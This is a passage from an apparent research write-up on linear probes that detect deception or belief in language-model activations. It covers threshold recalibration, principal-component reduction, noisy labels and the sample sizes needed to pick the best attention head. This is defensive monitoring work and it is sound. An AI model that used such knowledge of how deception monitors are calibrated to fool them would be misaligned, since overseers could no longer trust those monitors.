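A researcher who reported only the recall of 43% might think that the probe had partly stopped working. Resetting the threshold on negatives from the new setting restores the original figures. This requires no new positive examples, which helps when deception is rare, but it requires many negatives. With 300 negatives, a 1% false alarm rate means only three false alarms, and the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

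### What the remedies cost

New templates help with both training and testing, but someone has to write them and check their labels. More varied stories also differ more in topic and style, and they can be harder for a single probe to classify when each direction works only for some of the stories.

A probe needs fewer labelled examples when it is trained on fewer dimensions. In the example with 400 training stories, keeping only 64 principal components would raise accuracy from 53% to 65% if those components contained the whole signal. Accuracy would stay at 53% if they contained about 14% of the squared separation between the classes. But such a probe gives zero weight to everything outside its components, as *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) notes.

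*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) learns the components from plentiful unlabelled text and saves the labelled examples for the probe. But general text may vary little in who believes what, so its main components could leave this out. Reducing the activations to fewer components can also help when some labels are wrong, as a few of BigToM's are. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) shows that linear probes on the full activations of image networks can overfit wrong labels, and limits this by choosing how many components to keep.

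If researchers choose the best head on a separate set of stories, they don't need to correct the final test, which then takes 780 stories instead of 2,400. But the selection set has to be large enough to find the right head. If only one of 1,024 independent heads carries the signal, with 55% accuracy, it takes about 1,700 stories for that head to score highest 80% of the time. The total is then about 2,500 stories, and the chance of passing both steps is only 64%, compared with 80% for testing every head on 2,400. Selection works better if several heads carry the signal, because any of them will do. Researchers can also use the selection set to try different penalties and numbers of components without inflating the final score. Cross-validation on the training stories can replace the selection set, but it requires fitting every probe several times.
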